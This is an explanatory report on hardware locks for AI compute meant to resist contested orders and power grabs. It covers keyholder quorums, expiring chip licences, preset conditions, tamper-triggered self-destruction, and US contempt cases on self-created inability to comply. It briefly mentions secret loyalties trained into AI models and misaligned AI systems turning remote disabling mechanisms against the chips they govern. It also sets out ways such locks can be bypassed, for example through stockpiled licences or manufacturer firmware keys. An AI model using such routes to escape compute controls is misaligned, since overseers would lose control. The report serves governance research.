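# Automatic refusal or keyholder judgement when orders to use AI compute are contested

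## What is a contested order for AI compute, and what can keyholders do about it?

AI compute is the processing power that companies and governments use to train and run AI models. The most capable models need data centres with many thousands of specialised chips, and whoever operates such a data centre can normally decide alone what runs on it. Some researchers have proposed splitting that control among several keyholders. These are people or bodies, such as a regulator, an independent auditor or an international agency, whose cryptographic approval the chips would need before running certain work.

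Suppose a country has adopted such a scheme, and its president invokes an emergency statute and orders the keyholders to release the largest cluster to a new agency. The attorney general has written an opinion supporting the order, the opposition says the emergency is invented, and no court has ruled. This is a contested order, meaning an official order about compute whose legality or legitimacy people seriously dispute when it arrives. The keyholders might judge the order on its merits, or the system's designers might have decided years earlier that the chips would stay locked whatever anyone now thinks of the order.

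### Why a small group would want the compute

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research nonprofit Forethought, that AI could help a few people seize power. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, whose ability to refuse has limited what leaders can do. AI that outperforms the best human experts at things like weapons design, hacking and political strategy could remove this limit. Leaders could replace staff and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to them. An executive at an AI company could train secret loyalties into a model, which would then pass them on to the models it helped to build. A few people could also keep the strongest systems for themselves.

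Compute bears most directly on that last danger, exclusive access. A model needs chips to run, and the number of copies that can work at once depends on the number of chips. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a system that used computation as efficiently as a human brain. Chips are also easier to control than the alternatives. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons: training runs draw enough power to be detected, suppliers can deny people access to chips, and anyone can count operations.

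The argument is a forecast, and its scenarios are hypothetical. The historical evidence is mixed. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but very few in mature democracies, where soldiers stay loyal to the institutions. A lock on the largest clusters would also address only part of the danger, because someone could plant a secret loyalty in a model during a training run that every keyholder had properly approved.

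Forethought proposes, among other remedies, distributing decision-making authority over AI development and deployment. That could mean stronger boards inside AI companies, contracts that let both company and government veto dangerous projects, or agreements between states. For military AI, Davidson and his co-authors suggest that large operations might need approval from several senior officials, with a possible veto for a court. The idea of a shared cryptographic key for compute comes not from them but from Sastry and colleagues. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a divided "start switch" for large computing jobs, intended mainly for dangerous training runs. A keyholder scheme against power grabs combines the two proposals.

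### Orders that are valid on paper

Many power grabs begin with legal measures instead of military force, which makes the keyholders' job harder. *Autocratic Legalism*, a 2018 essay by the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele, describes how leaders use an electoral mandate and formally valid law to dismantle the checks on their power. Such leaders, she writes, arrive "with a phalanx of lawyers". (According to de Sa e Silva, Corrales coined the term "autocratic legalism" and Scheppele made it widely known.) Her main case is Hungary, where Viktor Orbán's party won 68 per cent of the seats in parliament in 2010 with 53 per cent of the vote. That was enough to rewrite the constitution, which a single two-thirds vote could amend. A lower retirement age for judges opened up nearly half the presidencies of the lower courts. Orbán also enlarged the constitutional court while giving it many more cases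 to hear, as Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had done in Turkey, so critics could not tell whether he was packing the court or adding judges to handle the extra work.

A keyholder can't simply rely on whether an order is lawful. An honest lawyer may well advise that it is, because the people behind it changed the law first. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state moves all frontier AI development into a new agency on national security grounds, and only much later, after election victories and emergency powers, dissolves the legislature. The instruction to hand compute to that agency would have looked like ordinary administration.

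Scheppele's warning sign is a sustained attack on the institutions meant to check the leader. Such an attack consists of many acts over months or years, so a keyholder who sees one order at a time could miss it. But elected governments also reorganise agencies and reform courts for good reasons, and keyholders who treated every such order as the start of a coup would obstruct the people voters had chosen.

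### How a quorum works

Keyholders usually share control through a k-of-n quorum, which requires at least k of the n keyholders to approve. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026), a paper about signed orders to halt AI agents, describes a simple version in which a decision takes effect once k different registered signers have validly signed the same text. Each signs independently, and a second signature from the same signer doesn't count.

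If there are nine keyholders and the threshold is five, any five can release the compute. Blocking a release takes n − k + 1 keyholders, where n is the number of keyholders and k is the threshold, so here it also takes five. With a threshold of seven, three could block. Sastry and colleagues describe the extreme version, in which the chips start work only when all parties have signed, so each party holds a veto.

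A keyholder's silence has the same effect as refusal, since someone who is ill, in hiding or under arrest adds no signature. The cryptography proves who signed, but not whether they were right to sign or whether someone was threatening their families.

Sastry and colleagues cite as a precedent permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons that require several authorised people to act together. The comparison is imperfect because those locks stop people from using a weapon without authority from the top, whereas a quorum against power grabs has to hold when the order comes from the top. AI clusters also run around the clock, while nuclear weapons sit unused. Sastry and colleagues also point out that a veto can concentrate power as well as spread it, because every veto-holder gains leverage over everyone else. They add that keyholders need to know what a job is for, and the details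 may be commercial or state secrets.

All of this is still theoretical. In April 2026, Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-level controls and put shared cryptographic control of training runs in the lowest of four feasibility classes, "speculative". Ansari wrote that no prototype existed and listed unsolved problems, including who selects the signatories, how to manage the keys and what to do when a signatory stops responding. No pilot on frontier AI compute was known as of early December 2026.

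### From full discretion to no means of complying

Designs for such a system differ in how much they leave to the keyholders when the order arrives. At one end, the keyholders have full discretion. They read the order, take advice, perhaps talk to one another, and decide whether to sign. They can notice things no designer foresaw, such as a suspicious deadline or a rival order from a court. But whoever wants the compute can try to influence them through their careers, relatives and political opinions.

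A preset condition takes some of that freedom away. The designers choose a test in advance, and its result decides whether the chips unlock. The test depends on a trigger input, which is an outside fact or signed message such as the record of a legislative vote or a court ruling. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a 2025 design study, describes a version for international agreements. Chips would enforce an agreed set of rules, and changing the rules would require signatures from certain key states or from a large majority of members. Persuading one official would then achieve little, and an attacker would target whoever produces the trigger input. The study also acknowledges a limit that matters a great deal for power grabs, which is that a rule can only separate uses that differ in the computation itself. A chip searching software for vulnerabilities, for example, cannot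 detect whether its user means to repair or exploit them.

A dead-man mechanism locks the compute when an expected renewal or signal fails to arrive. For instance, the keyholders might have to sign a new compute licence every 30 days. A licence is a signed digital permission that lets a chip run for a set time or amount of work. Arresting the keyholders would then not help someone who wants to use the cluster, because it would lock within a month without their signatures, though that person could still force them to keep signing.

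Inability to comply is at the far end of the range, where the person who receives the order has no means of carrying it out. The keyholders may have destroyed their keys, or the designers may never have created a key that permits the ordered use. Threats and clever arguments then can't succeed, but this deters only people who know that the keyholder can't comply. An official who believes that a keyholder is hiding a spare key may carry out the threat anyway. In a legitimate emergency, a unanimous legislature would also be as unable to get the order carried out as a usurper would.

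Preset conditions, dead-man mechanisms and inability to comply can all act as automatic triggers, which refuse an order or lock the compute without a human decision at the time. People made the decision earlier, when they chose the condition, the renewal period or which key would be missing. They knew less about the case then, but were probably under less pressure.

### Two ways to be wrong

A system of this kind can fail by releasing compute on an illegitimate order (a wrongful release) or by withholding it when the order is legitimate (a wrongful refusal). Making one of these failures rarer usually makes the other more common.

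If each of n keyholders signs with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least k sign is the sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i keyholders out of n. For illustration, if pressure makes each keyholder sign an illegitimate order with probability 0.3, the order succeeds about 10 per cent of the time under a 5-of-9 rule and about 0.4 per cent of the time under a 7-of-9 rule. If each keyholder is reachable and willing to sign a legitimate order with probability 0.9, the order fails about one time in a thousand under the 5-of-9 rule and about one time in nineteen under the 7-of-9 rule.

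The low chances of wrongful release depend heavily on the keyholders judging independently. The attorney general's opinion goes to all nine at once, and if it convinces one of them, it will probably convince others with the same training. If all nine always gave in together, the chance of wrongful release would go back up to 30 per cent under either rule. This is perhaps the best reason to consider automatic refusal, since a good argument has no effect on a fixed rule. However, a mistake in a fixed rule affects every order to which it applies.

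The two errors also differ in how hard they are to undo. Researchers at Forethought fear that people who seized power with AI could hold it indefinitely. A wrongful refusal often causes only a delay, because the government can go to court or to the legislature and try again. But during a war or a large cyberattack, a two-week delay may do damage that no later ruling can repair.

### Orders to release and orders to shut off

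Governments may order compute to be shut off as well as unlocked. Sometimes they should, for example when thieves have taken control of a cluster or a model on it is behaving dangerously. But a leader consolidating power might give the same order to take AI away from a rival company, a regional government or an opposition that uses it to scrutinise the executive. Forethought recommends sharing AI capabilities among independent actors so that they can check one another. Shutting off everyone else's compute would prevent this and give the leader exclusive access without unlocking any more chips.

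Locking chips by default makes an illegitimate release order harder to carry out but an illegitimate shut-off order easier. Under the 30-day licence with a 5-of-9 quorum, someone could shut down the cluster without any signatures by detaining five keyholders or cutting their communications so that they cannot sign. Letting chips run until a quorum signs a stop order prevents this, but it also lets whoever already controls a cluster keep using it, including a president who has lost an election and refuses to leave.

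Sastry and colleagues warn that malicious actors, or misaligned AI systems, could turn a remote disabling mechanism against the computers it was meant to govern. Ansari thinks the main obstacle to remote disablement is political, because many states would refuse to give anyone else that leverage. Some proposals would require several jurisdictions to agree before a shut-off, but Ansari says nobody has worked one out in detail.

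In the United States, federal policy now bears on both kinds of order. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued on 5 June 2026, directs national security agencies to ensure that no commercial entity can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which US forces depend. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, describes this in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* as a demand for no "kill switches", with loss of the contract as the penalty. A company acting as keyholder for military compute would conflict with that policy if it withheld a release or triggered a shut-off.

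The restriction covers commercial entities and adversaries, and does not mention courts, legislators or public inspectors. The principle behind it, that accountability runs from voters through elected leaders and down the chain of command, would still apply to keyholders from those groups. The memorandum defines that chain as the means of exercising authority "to accomplish a lawful objective", but when an order is contested, the keyholders and the president disagree about whether its objective is lawful.

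## How can chips refuse an order without anyone deciding?

When keyholders and a president disagree about whether an order is lawful, they have to settle the dispute before the chips unlock. Designers can avoid this by building the refusal into the hardware years earlier. Engineers have worked out several ways to do it, though mostly to stop smugglers, thieves and treaty violators. A government that already occupies the data centre is harder to stop, because it has time, physical access and no need to hide.

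### Licences that run out

Offline licensing is the most developed of these ideas. An AI chip would work only while it held an up-to-date compute licence, which it would check itself, without an internet connection. Two groups of policy researchers, Aarne et al. and Kulp et al., proposed this to enforce export controls. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, turned the proposal into a design for firmware, the low-level code that runs directly on a chip.

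In that design, a licence is a small file containing a number of clock cycles, the identity of one chip and a serial number. A regulator signs the file with a private key. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, which can only check signatures. When the chip starts up, it looks in its memory for a licence and checks that the file names this chip, the serial number is higher than any it has used before, the number of cycles makes sense and the signature is genuine. If the licence passes, the chip records the serial number, adds the cycles to a meter and begins work. The meter counts down as the chip runs, and at zero the chip halts until it finds another licence. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days.

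Petrie points out that a chip owner could save licences instead of using them. This would be an obvious preparation for someone planning to seize power, since a ministry that had saved a year's licences could keep running its chips after the keyholders stopped signing. Petrie proposes making the owner prove that the chips have used their old licences before the regulator signs new ones.

A later design makes stockpiling harder. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip, each controlling a circuit that the chip needs to compute correctly. A block generates a nonce, a random number used only once. The chip's owner sends the nonce to the signers, who sign a licence valid only for that nonce. The block checks the licence, adds the permitted amount to its allowance and subtracts one for every operation. When the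 allowance reaches zero, the block halts its circuit. Nobody can prepare a licence before the block produces its nonce, and each licence works only once. The signers could still grant a huge allowance or approve several requests in a row, so preventing a stockpile depends on their restraint.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip with 80 billion transistors, and an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the circuits they guard. Petrie chose a dead-man mechanism because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place. The same reasoning applies to a seized data centre, where new occupants who cut the network cables to block a shut-off message would also cut off their supply of licences.

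The lock covers the whole chip and takes effect when the allowance runs out, which could be minutes or weeks after the signers stop signing. One valid licence unlocks it again. In the embedded design, the allowance also resets to zero whenever the chip powers on. If the electricity failed during a raid, the raiders would lose whatever time the old licence had left. A legitimate operator would also lose that time in an ordinary power cut and would need fresh signatures for every chip before restarting.

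Nobody has put this on AI chips yet. In 2024 Petrie estimated that a firmware proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six, and NVIDIA's documentation suggested that the H100 already had the necessary security features. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) reported that offline licensing did not exist on current hardware, and that many chips already in use lacked the firmware needed to add it. Ansari classifies embedded off-switches as still requiring research, with no working prototype. The closest commercial product is Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features under licence.

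A chip could also slow down instead of stopping. Ansari describes a version of offline licensing, from the research organisation RAND, in which an unlicensed chip falls back to 1 per cent of its performance. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) simulated a more gradual control on a model of an NVIDIA A100 chip. Cutting some of the chip's memory-system resources to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80 per cent. The switch would work within one clock cycle, and performance would settle within 80,000 cycles, well under a thousandth of a second. If a signed message triggered the switch, checking the signature would probably cause most of the delay.

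Throttling would make a wrongful refusal less harmful, since essential services could continue at reduced speed. It would also leave a usurper with a fifth of a very large cluster's computing power. Ma and colleagues consider triggering the throttle with either a signed message from a trusted authority or a detector on the chip that classifies the model's behaviour. The people occupying the building could block the message, and the detector might not flag a model that does what they ask. A throttle that starts when a licence expires would be more dependable against them.

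### How long should a licence last?

Someone who takes over a cluster the day after it received a 30-day licence has 29 days of use left. A seizure at a random moment would leave 15 days on average, but people who plan one can find out the renewal date. Shorter licences leave less time but require more renewals, any of which can fail because of a network fault, a software error or a signer's illness.

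If each of the m renewals in a year fails independently with probability f, the chance of at least one false lockout that year is 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ. The table uses f = 0.1 per cent purely for illustration.

| Licence length | Most use left after a seizure | Renewals a year | Yearly chance of a false lockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 90 days | 4 | 0.4% |
| 30 days | 30 days | 12 | 1.2% |
| 7 days | 7 days | 52 | 5.1% |
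| 1 day | 1 day | 365 | 31% |

To make daily renewal as safe from accidents as monthly renewal, the signers could afford only one failure in about 30,000 attempts.

This assumes that a licence lapses as soon as one renewal fails. Signers can do much better by renewing early. If they sign every day but each licence lasts seven days, a single missed renewal has no effect, and the cluster locks only after a week of failures. After a seizure, the cluster would run for at most seven days, and independent accidents would almost never cause a lockout. Long interruptions, such as a cyberattack on the signers or a war, could still cause one because they stop many renewals in a row. The shortest safe licence is therefore a little longer than the longest innocent interruption that the designers want the cluster to survive. Petrie similarly recommends licences valid for several days, with satellite links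 or hand-carried storage devices as backup routes.

Early renewal requires changing the embedded design so that each new licence replaces the old allowance or the chip caps the total. As designed, every valid licence adds to the allowance, so if signers issued a seven-day licence each day, the cluster would have about six months in reserve after one month.

A licence that counts operations doesn't expire on a set date. A "30-day" licence allows 30 days of full use, which an operator could spread over several months. An idle chip keeps its allowance, so the operator could report normal use while saving some of it. Petrie and Aarne (2025) raise this problem in *Part II* of a three-part report on hardware guarantees, and suggest either a secure real-time clock or compulsory usage reports.

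Whether 29 days is too long depends on what the cluster could do in that time. A month is probably too short to replace a civil service with AI systems, but long enough for a hacking campaign against the opposition. A false lockout usually ends when the signers respond, so short licences are easier to justify for clusters whose interruption would only be expensive than for those that run hospitals or air defences.

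### Conditions that a chip can check

Unlike an expiring licence, which locks the compute when a signal fails to arrive, a preset condition depends on the signal's content and needs hardware that can apply a rule. Petrie and Aarne's version of this hardware, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), combines a "guarantee processor", a small computer that outsiders can audit, with a secure enclosure that protects it from physical interference. In the strongest form, all data going into or out of the AI chip passes through a component that the guarantee processor controls, so the processor can monitor what the chip is working on and stop it.

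Their most detailed example is a limit on the size of a training run. Each guarantee processor counts the operations of its own chip. When it sends data, it attaches a list of its own count and those it has received from other chips. The receiving processor merges that list with its own, keeping the higher figure for each chip. This prevents a developer from hiding a large run by splitting it among many chips, and it avoids counting any operation twice.

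The same parts could enforce a condition that requires a parliamentary vote. The designers would store the parliament's public key in the guarantee processor, along with a rule such as "accept a release order only with a signed record of a two-thirds vote on that order, less than 60 days old". The parliament's clerk signs the record, which is the trigger input, and the operator loads it. The processor checks the signature, the date and the order's reference number, and unlocks the chips if all three are valid. The check would take a fraction of a second, though the vote might take weeks. A refusal is easy to reverse, because loading a valid record unlocks the chips.

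Location is the condition closest to practical use. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that governments require new AI chips to prove where they are in order to function. Ansari describes the usual method, in which servers in known places send the chip a cryptographic challenge and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A few dozen servers would be enough, at an estimated cost of under $1 million over several years.

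Companies and legislators have so far adopted ways to check where chips are, but not ways to make chips lock themselves. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that cloud companies outside the United States must prove where their rented-out NVIDIA chips are, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. The US Chip Security Act, which Congress was still negotiating in mid-November, would require exported chips to have some mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic on-site audits would satisfy this requirement. A location check would miss most domestic power grabs, because the cluster stays in the same building when different people take control of it.

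Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) designed a more political condition in *Resourced Authority*. In their mathematical model, people affected by an AI agent contribute units of a special currency for or against letting it run. Each side's support is (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)², where c₁, c₂ and so on are the individual contributions to that side. Five supporters who give 4 units each produce a total of (5 × 2)² = 100 for their side, while one opponent who gives 36 units produces 36. The supporters win although they spent only 20 units in total, because the formula gives more weight to the number of people than to their wealth.

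The agent gets compute if it is within an independently certified safety limit, support reaches a minimum level, and support exceeds opposition by a set margin. The margin is larger for starting the agent than for keeping it running, so small swings in opinion don't keep switching it on and off. The chips then receive the result in a signed licence that sets a budget with an expiry date.

This describes precisely how a public decision could control compute without an official weighing each case. But nobody has deployed it, and it assumes someone has already verified that every contributor is a different real person. Chandra and his co-authors also exclude military systems and irreversible harms from its scope, which would rule out many of the orders keyholders would worry about most.

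### Keys that nobody can supply

Keyholders can make themselves unable to comply by destroying their keys. Under a 5-of-9 rule, once five have done so, the other four can never reach a quorum. The chips keep running until their current licence ends, so destroying keys on the day of a coup would stop the cluster only at the next renewal.

Whether anyone can repair this depends on where the chip stores the public key. Petrie's 2024 design stores it in the firmware, so the chip's manufacturer could sign new firmware containing a replacement public key, and the cluster would run again. The embedded off-switch has the key wired permanently into the circuit, so nobody can replace it, and the chips become permanently unusable if every matching private key is gone.

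Petrie treats this as an attack to prevent and recommends encrypted backups in several places. That is sensible for ordinary operation, but each backup is a problem for a keyholder who wants to be unable to comply, because an official with enough force or patience might find it. A scheme probably can't provide both reliable recovery and a convincing inability to comply for the same key. Petrie also suggests giving different batches of chips different keys, to limit the damage from a theft. This would also let keyholders permanently disable part of a cluster and keep the rest.

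Holding some keys abroad is less drastic. Officials at home could not supply the missing signatures, but keyholders in other countries still could. This protects the domestic officials but does less to keep politics out of the scheme, because the foreign keyholders have full discretion and their own governments can pressure them. A legitimate government would also need another state's consent to use its own compute.

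Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider a different arrangement for rival blocs of countries in *Part III* of the flexHEG report. Each bloc would build its own security processor to the same specification, and all data would pass through both. If their outputs differed, the device would lock without anyone deciding that it should. Neither bloc would have to trust the other's processor. However, one faulty or sabotaged processor could disable the chip. Three processors with a majority vote would tolerate a single fault.

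A time lock prevents release before a set time. A guarantee processor with a trustworthy clock could hold every unusual release order for 14 days, and no keyholder could shorten the wait. Petrie and Aarne use such a delay to reinforce their limit on training runs. If chips halt a job at 10²⁶ operations, a developer might save the partly trained model and continue training it in a new job. But if the chips reject outside data until an auditor or a public blockchain has had a record of it for three months, reaching 10²⁷ operations would take ten restarts and at least 30 months.

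A time lock can also be purely mathematical, with no need for a trusted clock. The designer encrypts a key so that recovering it requires calculating 2 raised to the power 2ᵗ, modulo a large number N. Without the factors of N, the only known general method is to start with 2 and square it repeatedly, t times. Each squaring needs the previous result, so a faster computer helps but extra computers don't. The designer must destroy the factors, since anyone who has them can skip the wait. The opening date is approximate because it depends on the speed of future computers. Both kinds of time lock end without anyone's help, which makes them the mildest form of inability. They give courts and legislators time to act, but if they do nothing, the compute goes to whoever asked for it.

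Designers could also make part of a chip's logic unmodifiable so that the chip could never accept certain rule changes, an option Petrie and Aarne discuss. This could guarantee a minimum level of performance that no later update could remove, which would limit the damage from a malicious shut-off order. It is hard to set the minimum high enough to protect anyone without also leaving a usurper with useful compute. If researchers later found a security flaw in the unmodifiable logic, they couldn't fix it without the cooperation of the chips' users.

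Another proposal would let chips exchange data at high speed only within a fixed group, so that nobody could join them into a larger cluster, even if ordered to. Ansari rates such chips as speculative. Companies have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, so the restriction may no longer be useful by the time anyone builds the chips.

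### Chips that disable themselves

All these locks depend on the chip's circuits staying as designed, but a government in control of the data centre could bring in engineers to alter them. Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert attackers, who need to avoid detection, from overt ones, who don't. Seals and cameras that reveal interference may deter covert attackers, but a leader who has already taken over the courts and the police would have little reason to care about being detected. Against an overt attacker, the chip's enclosure has to respond by itself before the attacker gets through it.

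Usually, a fine mesh of conductors surrounds the electronics, and a circuit constantly measures the mesh's electrical properties. Cutting or drilling the mesh changes the measurements. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation, voltage spikes and sudden changes in temperature, and a battery keeps them working without mains power. The response can begin within milliseconds.

The response depends on what the designers want to protect. Erasing the secret keys keeps data confidential and prevents the device from passing as genuine afterwards, but the AI chip may still compute. To stop an attacker from using it, the response has to disable the chip permanently, which no later vote or court ruling could reverse. Petrie and Aarne list several methods, such as discharging a capacitor through sensitive components or triggering thousands of one-way electronic fuses. They also mention nanothermite, which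 burns extremely hot, as a more experimental option.

Tamper response is the only mechanism here that manufacturers have used commercially for decades, though to protect small cryptographic devices rather than AI chips. In April 2025, four products from IBM and Private Machines had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's security standard for such devices. Nobody had publicly broken them, although someone had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers could probably defeat the best current enclosures, and the cost per device is hard to estimate.

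Heat makes the technique difficult to scale up to AI hardware. One NVIDIA B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, and the air or liquid that cools it has to cross the protective barrier. Enclosing a whole rack makes the engineering easier, but one breach then exposes many chips, and one broken component may force someone to open the enclosure. Automatic destruction also makes false alarms far more damaging than they are with licences. A missed renewal stops a chip for a few hours or days, while a faulty sensor could destroy the chip and everything else in its enclosure.

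Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing new security hardware into all the leading AI chips might take one to four years. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier use.

### Where people still decide

In each of these designs, some people can still change the outcome. Chandra and his colleagues write that whoever holds the licence-signing key that the hardware trusts is the governing authority. Their formula calculates who should get compute, but its result reaches the chips only as a signed licence, so the keyholder can run the chips when the formula rejects a request or stop them when it approves one. A preset condition of this sort guides the signers, but it can bind them only if the chip itself checks it.

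Dead-man mechanisms are less automatic than they sound, because signers who are free and reachable decide at each renewal whether to sign. If they sign a seven-day licence daily, a government has 365 chances a year to pressure them. A 30-day licence signed monthly reduces that to 12, but gives an intruder more time before the licence expires.

Checking the rule on the chip moves the authority to whoever can update the chip. Petrie warns that anyone with the manufacturer's firmware-signing key could make altered firmware look legitimate. If the licence check is in firmware signed with a single key, a government could bypass all nine keyholders in a 5-of-9 scheme by ordering the manufacturer to issue a version without the check.

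Petrie and Aarne would therefore also require a quorum to approve each update, with a higher threshold for replacing the whole system than for adjusting a number within a set range. Updates could also change who approves later updates, so a large enough quorum could abolish the rule. That is a risk if the members are under pressure, but it may be the only way to correct a mistake. An operator who preferred the old rule could skip a voluntary update, so each licence could specify the oldest acceptable version of the rules, and a chip with an older version would stop. Operators with three-month licences could still ignore a new rule for up to three months.

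Somebody also has to write the rule and supply its inputs. In Chandra's model, the operator of the AI agent chooses the minimum level of support and the winning margins, and outside experts certify the safety limit, so both groups affect the result before anyone contributes any currency. The hardware can confirm facts such as which AI model ran and how much compute it used. It can't confirm whether the AI model did harm, which Chandra leaves to an audit or a court-like process, with a right of appeal. Hardware checks are limited in the same way when an order is contested. A chip can verify that a court's key signed a ruling, but a government that recently replaced the judges may now control that key.

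Petrie's two papers leave open who should authorise the use of chips. The 2025 paper treats the question as out of scope but mentions national regulators and treaty members as candidates. The 2024 paper advises against giving chip manufacturers this role because they might hesitate to refuse a licence for fear of bad publicity.

International agreements seem to leave much of the enforcement to people. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling frontier AI development. Seven include on-site inspectors, four include kill switches and only three include offline licensing. The paper's last resort is for the operator to cut power to the whole facility. This works at once and needs no new chips, but whoever controls the building can turn the power back on.

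## Do courts accept inability to comply as an excuse?

A keyholder who cannot release compute may have to prove that to a judge. American judges enforce their orders through contempt of court. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience, while civil contempt pressures people to obey by fining or jailing them until they do.

American courts accept genuine impossibility as a defence to civil contempt, because pressure is pointless against someone who can't obey. In *United States v. Rylander* (1983), the Supreme Court wrote that a court "will not be blind to evidence that compliance is now factually impossible". The person claiming impossibility has to supply that evidence. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set out the procedure in *FTC v. Affordable Media, LLC* (1999). Whoever alleges contempt must show by clear and convincing evidence that the accused broke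 a specific and definite order. The accused must then explain "categorically and in detail" why they couldn't comply.

Judges also consider whether the person could have complied another way. The Ninth Circuit (2017) rejected Villwock's impossibility claim, noting that he could always have used a monitor approved by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. A keyholder who had lost a key would probably have to show that there was no backup and no way to get a replacement.

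All this applies only to court orders. A keyholder who ignored a president's instruction would not be in contempt until the government had persuaded a judge to order the release. An independent judge would usually do so only after finding the instruction lawful, which would weaken the keyholder's case for refusing. If the president had already replaced the judges, the ruling would be weak evidence that the instruction was legitimate, but the keyholder could still go to jail for defying it.

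### A trust that removed its owners

The facts of *Affordable Media* are unusually close to an automatic refusal trigger. Denyse and Michael Anderson ran a telemarketing company that sold "media units" for $5,000 each. Its sales staff promised buyers a share of the income from television advertisements for consumer products, with a 50 per cent return within 60 to 90 days. The business behind the advertisements was paying earlier investors with later investors' money. The Andersons' company raised at least $13 million and kept an estimated $6.3 million in commission.

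In July 1995, almost two years before they joined this scheme, the couple had set up a trust in the Cook Islands. They and a local company, AsiaCiti, were the trustees. The trust agreement defined an "event of duress", which included any order from a court anywhere in the world that might restrict what the trustees did with the money. Any trustee living where the event occurred would automatically lose the position. A US court order would therefore remove the Andersons as trustees and leave sole control with AsiaCiti, which was beyond the reach of US judges.

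The FTC sued in April 1998, and a judge ordered the couple to bring the money back. On 12 May they asked AsiaCiti by fax to return it. AsiaCiti replied that the court's order was an event of duress, removed the couple as trustees and refused, as the clause was designed to ensure.

The judge found the Andersons in contempt on 4 June and held three more hearings to give them a chance to comply. They tried to make their children trustees, but AsiaCiti removed the children too. On 17 June the judge sent the couple to jail, where they stayed until December.

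On appeal, the Andersons argued that they had no control over the money. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, because they had kept their role as "protectors" of the trust. Protectors could appoint new trustees and decide whether an event of duress had happened, since the definition depended on the protector's opinion. A protector's written certificate was conclusive, so the Andersons could have stopped the automatic clause from applying by certifying in writing that there was no duress.

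Their behaviour also counted against them. They had earlier taken more than $1 million out of the trust to pay taxes, apparently without difficulty. When the FTC told the judge that they were protectors, they immediately tried to resign, which suggested that they knew how much power the role gave them.

The Andersons claimed that inability to comply is a complete defence even when people bring it on themselves. The judges were "not certain" of that, and they left open what would have happened if the Andersons had truly given up control. But they set an especially high burden of proof for trusts of this kind, because an owner can send the trustee an instruction knowing that the trustee will ignore it.

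The contempt ruling did little to recover the money. According to Alper Law's *FTC v. Affordable Media Case Analysis*, the FTC had to sue the trustee separately in the Cook Islands, and that case ended in December 2002 with a payment of about $1.2 million. A judgment of $26.6 million against the couple still stands. Alper Law sells such trusts and has a commercial reason to stress how well this one protected the couple's money. Still, jailing someone doesn't release money that only someone else can release, and a court could likewise punish a keyholder without getting any compute released.

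### Inability that people bring on themselves

Three years later the Eleventh Circuit answered the question the Ninth Circuit had left open, in *In Re Stephan Jay Lawrence* (2002). Lawrence put an estimated $7 million into an offshore trust in January 1991, two months before arbitrators ordered him to pay $20.4 million. Later amendments blocked any use of his powers over the trust under duress, and then excluded him from ever benefiting from it. He went bankrupt in 1997. When a bankruptcy court ordered him to hand over the money, he named the official in charge of his bankruptcy as the trust's new trustee. The existing trustees did not respond, and Lawrence said he could do nothing more.

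The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, found that he still had control because he could appoint trustees who could make him a beneficiary again. He also had to show "in good faith all reasonable efforts" to comply, and an appointment he must have expected the trustees to ignore did not qualify.

The judges added that Lawrence would have lost even if he had proved impossibility, because he had caused it himself. He objected that he had arranged everything before the bankruptcy case began. They held that this made no difference, because he had obviously set up the trust to protect his money in an arbitration he expected to lose.

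This reasoning is awkward for a keyholder scheme, because the scheme's designers would be trying to defeat certain future orders and would have said so in their papers. A government lawyer could quote those papers in court, as the Ninth Circuit quoted articles by planners of offshore trusts.

The comparison is weaker in other ways. Lawrence and the Andersons were keeping money for themselves that other people had a claim to, whereas a keyholder gains nothing personally from a locked cluster. The Eleventh Circuit also relied on a rule of Florida law against using trusts to shield one's own money from creditors. No known court decision addresses whether people who give up a power for a public purpose have "created" their inability in the same sense.

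Some judges have not followed the strict line, according to people who sell offshore trusts. *Contempt of Court* (Asset Protection News, 2014) cites a case called *Bellinger* as evidence that a competently prepared trust will keep its owner out of jail. This is weak support for relying on the defence, because the newsletter's readers are potential customers.

The Eleventh Circuit did set one limit, which is that jail for civil contempt may continue only while it has a realistic chance of producing compliance. A judge who becomes convinced that the prisoner will never give in must release him. Lawrence got out in December 2006, after about six and a quarter years, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. A keyholder who truly had no key should in principle go free at once, but only if the judge believed he had none. This matches the economist Thomas Schelling's point that inability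 protects people from threats only when the other side knows about it.

### What a judge would look for in a compute lock

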